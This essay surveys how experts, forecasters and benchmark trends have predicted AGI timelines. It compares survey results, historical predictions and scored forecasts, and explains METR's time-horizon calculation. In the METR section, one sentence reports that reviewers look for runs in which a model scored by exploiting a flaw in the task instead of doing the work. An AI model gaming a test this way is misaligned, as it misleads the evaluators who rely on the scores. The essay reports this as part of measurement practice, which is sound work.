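The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. They could agree years after AGI arrives, especially if companies have already announced it several times and experts have grown wary of the claims. The panel's date may therefore be later than the dates its members would give for AGI's arrival.

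Questions about what the panel will think are easy to misread. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked which scenario the average panelist would say was closest to reality. *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes the restriction to three options. The objection is sound, because a person who expects something between moderate and rapid progress has to pick one, and picking "rapid" doesn't mean they expect everything in its description. Murphy and colleagues give the 23% as the chance that the world will resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two.

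On questions where panelists could give a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Even if the institute could identify the experts with the best judgment, each of those experts' forecasts would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

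The panel's date is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts result. HLMI requires machines to do physical as well as mental tasks, and to do them more cheaply than people. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the remaining tasks, and allows a cost five times that of a human worker. AGI by that definition should arrive before HLMI, yet the panel's date is 2050 and the researchers' date for HLMI is 2042. The two groups contain different people, who answered sixteen months apart, and the institute's question about future agreement may add some delay. The comparison still suggests that neither date is precise to within a decade, even as a measure of what experts believe.

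### Whether current methods are enough

Some surveys cover how AGI might be reached as well as when. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

This result is evidence about whether current approaches will lead to AGI, although people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have that idea soon. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes from year to year as companies add new training techniques. A respondent who took the phrase to mean only larger models trained on more text could have said no in 2025 and still have expected rapid progress.

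In a small poll from October 2026, some researchers held both beliefs. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, as reported in PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be. When asked about timing, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Those last three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% of all respondents must belong to one of them and also think a breakthrough is necessary.

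These percentages are rough because the poll had only 103 respondents. The poll also can't show that opinion has shifted since the AAAI survey, because the questions and respondents were different.

### Who answers and who is missing

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, which would bias the results only if the people who responded differed from those who didn't. To check for differences, AI Impacts collected public information about people who had not responded. Women responded about two-thirds as often as average, and people whose first degree was from Asia responded 84% as often. The Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a full response would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

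These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts points to another, larger survey that had a 4% response rate and did not report any attempt to measure this kind of bias. But the checks cover only facts that AI Impacts could look up, such as gender and education, so nobody knows when the people who ignored the invitation expect AGI.

AI Impacts finds researchers to invite through their publications, but frontier companies publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from these companies. Other expert studies also include few of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included 272 experts, and only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier company.

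The gap matters because people at these companies seem to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical than the researchers at frontier companies that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. Both findings may be right, since industry includes people who don't work at frontier companies. Also, 25 interviews are too few to measure a difference precisely.

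Researchers at frontier companies may expect faster progress because they see new models early, because optimists are more likely to take such jobs, or because their employers depend on rapid progress. The interviews cannot separate these effects.

Adding the missing researchers might change the average forecast very little. In an example with invented numbers, frontier company staff make up 5% of a sample but should make up 15%, and they give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 while everyone else gives it about 48%. Correcting the sample raises the average from 50% to about 53%. Their absence matters much more to someone who thinks these researchers know things that others don't and would give their answers extra weight, though a survey cannot show whether that weight is justified.

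### Old answers and changing opinion

The 2042 date comes from answers that AI Impacts published 21 months after collecting them. Researchers' opinions can change a great deal in that time, as they did between 2022 and 2023. LEAP publishes much faster, but it also has trouble keeping up with AI progress. On May 8, 2026, while LEAP's survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that was already close to the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

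Some forecasters have changed their predictions substantially since both surveys. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. We do not know how many of LEAP's experts would now revise their dates.

AI Impacts defends collecting researchers' guesses about the future, though it does not present them as reliable forecasts. It argues that policymakers have to act on some guess, and that the answers can be used to correct false claims about what researchers think. The surveys serve this second purpose well, because they show that AI researchers disagree about whether AGI is near or far off.

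Surveys can also track changes in opinion if the questions stay the same, because peculiar wording should affect each round similarly. Forecasts of full automation have moved closer, as have forecasts of HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, reported a median estimate of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation. Seven years later, the median was 70 years.

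This trend does not show that the true date must be earlier than the latest survey suggests, because researchers who could foresee their next revision should already have made it. Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight if each were equally likely to go either way. Comparing forecasts with events gives a better reason to suspect that the dates are still too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that experts and superforecasters both expected less progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

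LEAP can follow the same people over time, so changes in their answers can't be caused by different people replying. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the panel's first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

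## Past AI predictions scored against what happened

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. Nothing close to such a machine existed by 1978 or 1985, when the two predictions ran out.

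People repeat these statements because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor sample of what researchers believed at the time. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists. Their answers, which are rarely quoted, suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### The pattern of 15 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the person gave a range, the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave probabilities, and the median answer if the source was a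 survey.

About a third of the dates, 34 of 95, lay 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had been similarly far off when they were made. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but late enough that nobody will hold the researcher to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. It failed, because of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of that person's expected death.

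Their finding that experts predict no differently from non-experts came from misreading one column of the spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction. According to Grace, an expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a layman who cited an expert could be counted as an expert. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was in both groups.

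Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictor's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The cluster remained after the correction, though it was much weaker among other AI researchers. The corrected data no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference.

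AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 entries, which leaves out duplicates and surveys. The six predictions made before 1980 were all unusually optimistic, so Simon and Minsky were not alone among people who made public predictions. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. A reader of Armstrong's first post on the data, *AI timeline predictions*, had already objected to counting a whole survey as one prediction, which gives dozens of cautious computer scientists the same weight as one person quoted in a magazine.

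AI predictions from before and after 2000 looked a similar number of years ahead. This gives some support to the idea that estimates may not depend on how much progress there has been. If people in 1970 and people in 2005 both say "twenty years", at least one group is wrong. But AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is not very surprising. Most of the later predictions can't be scored yet, and the median date in Armstrong and Sotala's database was 2030.

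### Short-range forecasts since 2016

The early record contains a few failed predictions by people who chose to make them publicly. Since 2016, researchers have also made many forecasts about specific, nearer events, and the predicted dates for some of these have passed.

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing simple Python code. Levermore (2023) checked all 32 predictions about six and a half years later. The median answers implied that AI would be able to do about 9 of the tasks by then, and he judged that it could do 10. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score got worse when he lengthened every predicted wait by half, and worse still when he shortened every wait by the same factor. So as of February 2023, the researchers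 had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. The score is approximate because some of Levermore's judgments were subjective and he had to round the probabilities.

Other scored forecasts from those years were also decent but not impressive. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions (Brundage 2018). He did best when he could extrapolate numbers, and worse when he relied on a few bullish experts or a sense that some subfield was hot. Metaculus found that its crowd clearly beat naive baselines on 152 resolved AI questions. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own year-ahead predictions. But a 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because an author can raise it by making safer predictions.

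Levermore also found that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and slower in robotics and games. The 2016 respondents had expected laundry folding to be feasible within about five and a half years, but it wasn't. They thought it would take fifty years for AI to have an even chance of coming up with and proving top-level theorems.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting risks to humanity. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for it. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

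One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the same result for three other AI questions, which were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

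| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but the results surprised both groups every time. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon removal. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

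Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals from both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But in the next round of forecasts, continuing a recent trend was also more accurate than most people's judgment about AI.

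### LEAP against events

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, began forecasting AI benchmark results in 2025. By October 2026, Todd, a panel member, could compare many of the forecasts with what happened.

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original research-level mathematics problems. Todd forecast that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel, but models reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models can't reliably get credit for faulty questions, so the corrections may account for some of the later rise. But the 40% score came before the revision and already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

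Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The problems change from quarter to quarter, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible change in difficulty could explain why a score expected in five years was reached within a few months.

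Forecasters also underestimated the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd had predicted about six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

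Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what steady growth looks like at low scores. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each time will soon predict scores that are far too low.

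Not everyone was too slow. A newsletter called AI Digest asked its readers at the end of 2024 to forecast the following year, and 421 did. They were mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the results:

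| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

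These readers predicted the next year's benchmark results well, and better than more eminent panels did on similar questions. But their accuracy wasn't associated with shorter timelines. When Epoch AI split them by when they expected high-level machine intelligence, those who said 2030 or earlier were no more accurate than those who said later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

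### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest miss on record is in mathematics. The December 2024 AI Impacts survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median date was about 2054, thirty years away. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October, Todd notes, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, a proof made with AI settled a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

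Later forecasts were better, but most were still far off. LEAP's questions were easier to satisfy, since AI only had to help substantially. The median expert gave that a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, 60% by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question may not resolve for some time, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

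A few people predicted it. In July 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. That same month, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Many informed people got this wrong. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many mathematicians would have agreed. The researchers in the survey also seem to have ranked famous open problems among the last things AI would master. As in the 2023 survey, they expected such a proof to come after high-level machine intelligence, this time by twelve years. This suggests that people were rating how impressive a feat is for a human instead of how hard it is for a machine.

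Getting the order of AI advances wrong is worse for AGI forecasts than getting their speed wrong. Forecasters can correct for a speed error by multiplying their time estimates, but if they have the order wrong, they don't know which of the remaining tasks are close, and the date of AGI depends on the last ones AI learns to do. Even if proofs came decades earlier than predicted, office work or household robots could still come later than predicted.

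### Company leaders, and Hinton on radiologists

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven high-profile public predictions about AI. As of September 2026, five had reached a verdict, with one hit and four misses. The misses are of quite different kinds.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Anyone who followed his advice made a bad career decision. But the Ledger bases its verdict on jobs, and Hinton's five-year prediction was about how well machines would read scans. The rising headcount doesn't show whether he was wrong about that, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists for their other work.

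Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger counts this prediction as missed, and it did miss its deadline. But the news site Observer reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product put the share at his company at "pretty much 100%". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a company figure from November 2026 of more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By these figures, Anthropic reached 90% somewhere between ten and twenty months after the prediction. They don't show when, or whether, the industry as a whole reached it, which is what many listeners took Amodei to mean. Programmers also do work other than writing code, so an AI that writes 90% of the code isn't necessarily doing 90% of their job.

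OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. The Ledger lists this as another miss, but the verdict is more debatable here. Consumer agents did poorly. Observer describes web browsers that struggled to attract users and a shopping feature, piloted with Walmart, that had underwhelming results. But programmers adopted agents quickly, and one coding agent was earning $500 million a year by September 2025. Altman also said "may", so nobody can score his prediction without knowing how likely he thought it was.

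Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. No system released that year came close. The prediction could turn out to be a few months early or decades early, depending on the definition of AGI.

The only hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's on the Olympiad gold medal, is odd too. In a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't said it would happen, and scoring predictions as hits or misses doesn't capture that well.

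Todd thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. The rule fits Amodei's prediction about code fairly well, but it fits Musk's badly. It is too early to test it on Amodei's next prediction. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would be handling most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

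In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of the essay's main predictions against evidence from mid-2026. Three are on track, one is wrong (he expected freely downloadable models to fade), two are open and two are too early to judge.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

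The scenario *AI 2027* makes an unusual number of checkable predictions because it gives figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power at particular dates. In February 2026, its authors compared their 2025 figures with events and estimated, for each one, how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

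The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, where the scenario had done well. To keep those seven from dominating, the authors averaged within each category first and got between 58% and 66%. The mean of all fifteen predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors' choice is sensible because the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, but an equally honest grader could have published 80%.

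Progress fell clearly short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was still only about 81% at the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls the actual progress "surprisingly slow". The grade for how much AI speeds up programming may be too harsh, though. The AI Futures Project later explained that the scenario had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, so real gains during the year only raised it to that starting estimate.

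By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue was growing faster than in the scenario, which had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The authors used this pace to revise their dates. In their scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which puts the same period between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

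The division rests on a big assumption, that the later part of the story will run at the same fraction of its predicted speed as the earlier part. The 2025 part of the scenario describes benchmarks rising and companies building data centers, and the authors admit that several of its descriptions were already true when they published. The 2027 part describes AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up many times over, which nothing that happened in 2025 tested. The authors don't treat the grade as decisive either. In August, when they already had this grade, their median dates for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2070.

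Older models can be graded in a similar way, by checking their inputs before the predicted dates arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the amount of computation the human brain performs to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Her median was 2050. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review of her model by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to the review, Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she had assumed that better methods would make a given amount of computing power go 30% further each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. That error alone was enough to throw off the date, and it was in the input Cotra had said she was least sure of.

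### Economic forecasts

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. He predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and it has. Even superforecasters who badly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics got its economic effects right.

The AI industry itself is the exception, because forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. LEAP's superforecasters guessed too low, and so did the much more bullish readers of AI Digest, who were off by nearly half when forecasting only a year ahead. LEAP members also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Spending on AI and use of it have grown faster than expected, but from a base so small that they barely show up in national statistics. A hundred billion dollars a year in revenue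 for two companies is about a third of one percent of what the American economy produces.

AI may be affecting employment in narrower groups. Observer argues that AI is displacing entry-level work first, citing unemployment among recent American college graduates, which was 5.7% at the end of 2025 when the overall rate was 4.4%. These figures alone don't show whether AI caused the gap, because other factors also affect hiring.

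Correct forecasts of small economic effects don't show who understood AI best. One person might have expected little change in GDP because AI would stay weak, and another because companies take years to adopt even very good tools. Both were right about GDP, but only the second was right about the technology. Anyone who predicts AGI by its economic effects has to say which reason they believe, because only the first implies that AGI is far off.

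### Correlated questions and forecasts not yet due

Since 2022, most scored forecasts of what AI can do have been too slow. There are three problems with concluding from this, as some of Todd's readers will, that forecasts of AGI must be too slow as well.

The questions overlap, so one surprise can cause several misses. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results probabilities of 2.3%, 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on language models getting much better, and three depended largely on reasoning or mathematics. If one unexpected advance produced all of them, the chance of the whole set could have been as high as 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but it is closer to one surprise than to four. The questions about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems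 are closely related to these four. Companies found ways to train models on problems with checkable answers, and performance on such problems rose sharply, but much of a normal job involves work that can't be checked that way.

The results also depend on which predictions are scored. The Ledger picks well-publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme, and Todd wrote his review after he knew how things had turned out. A subtler bias arises when long-range forecasts are scored before their dates arrive. Suppose a hundred researchers each predict a different achievement for 2054. In 2026, we can score only the predictions whose achievements have already happened, and all of those achievements came early. We can't score the predictions that turn out to be right or too optimistic until 2054 or later. Short deadlines have the opposite effect, because a prediction that something will happen by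 the end of 2025 can fail only by being too optimistic. These two effects could explain much of why executives seem to predict progress too early and academics too late, even if both groups are equally good at forecasting. Levermore avoided the problem by checking all 32 tasks on the same day, whether or not they had been achieved, and found no bias in either direction. The 2022 tournament also avoided it, by asking about fixed dates, and its forecasters really did expect slower progress than occurred.

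The last problem is that no forecast putting AGI decades away has reached its predicted date. The AGI forecasts that have, such as Simon's and Minsky's, came from optimists and were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute looked in the tournament data for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range views, which might have shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, but found none. Participants who did well on the short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risks of the coming century as those who did badly.

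Forecasters can't simply correct for past errors, because the size and direction of those errors have changed. A prominent researcher's prediction in the 1960s was several decades too early. The 2016 survey needed no adjustment when it was checked in 2023, and what a 2024 forecast about mathematics predicted happened in less than half the expected time. Nobody announced these changes in advance. If forecasters underestimated the last two years' progress, that is some reason to move their dates earlier, especially for abilities close to the ones that surprised them, but the size of the change is a matter of judgment.

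The first real test will come by 2030. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five of them answered.

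## How benchmark trends are turned into dates

In recent scored forecasts about AI, continuing the current trend has been more accurate than most people's judgment. To get a date for AGI this way, a forecaster needs a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily for years, and a level of that measure that counts as AGI. Researchers have built two fairly good measures. Choosing the level is harder, because it depends on what people mean by AGI.

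### Why one benchmark can't measure progress for long

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A test can also be too hard to measure progress. When every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the test could hardly have shown how much they had improved on the models of 2023. Most benchmarks are informative only for the short period when scores are in the middle. Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into models' training data.

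Old and new benchmarks don't form one long trend either. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Similarly, nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on tests that don't exist yet.

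Even when a benchmark works, its scores rank models without showing how far apart they are in ability. A rise from 40% to 50% could take a small improvement or a very large one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

METR and Epoch AI avoid these problems in different ways. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI works out a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that have taken it.

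### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. They range from spotting a suspicious file, which takes a person seconds, to speeding up code for graphics chips, which takes about eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

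Each model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored points by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the successes and failures. It gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 24 minutes.

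To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date in months)

The horizon then doubles every 1/*b* months. A slope of 0.28, for example, means one doubling about every 3.6 months.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR is interested in tasks whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system. A thousand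 one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, covered 170 tasks and 13 models. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports METR's calculation that, if this trend continued, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

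By then growth already seemed to be speeding up, though the evidence came from only a few models. METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and the faster pace held up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 alone. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of more than 10 if it doubles every 3.5 months.

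The essay's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress had come from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had expanded it very fast from a small base, and they couldn't keep up that pace once it used a large share of their computing power.

For a while nobody could tell whether this was right, because the tasks had become too easy for the models. In February 2026 METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Much of that uncertainty came from a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. In May METR warned that measurements above 16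 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the tasks with checkable answers. Estimates of horizons this long are still rough, because timing people on tasks that take days is slow and expensive.

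So the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The seven-month trend, continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, would have given a horizon of only about eight hours by then. METR's 2025 extrapolation was a mechanical calculation that involved no opinion about AI, but it was too slow, like most people's forecasts of the same period. The trend summarized six years of data reasonably well, but the pace had changed near the end of that period, and only a handful of models showed the change.

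### Reliable growth rates and unreliable horizons

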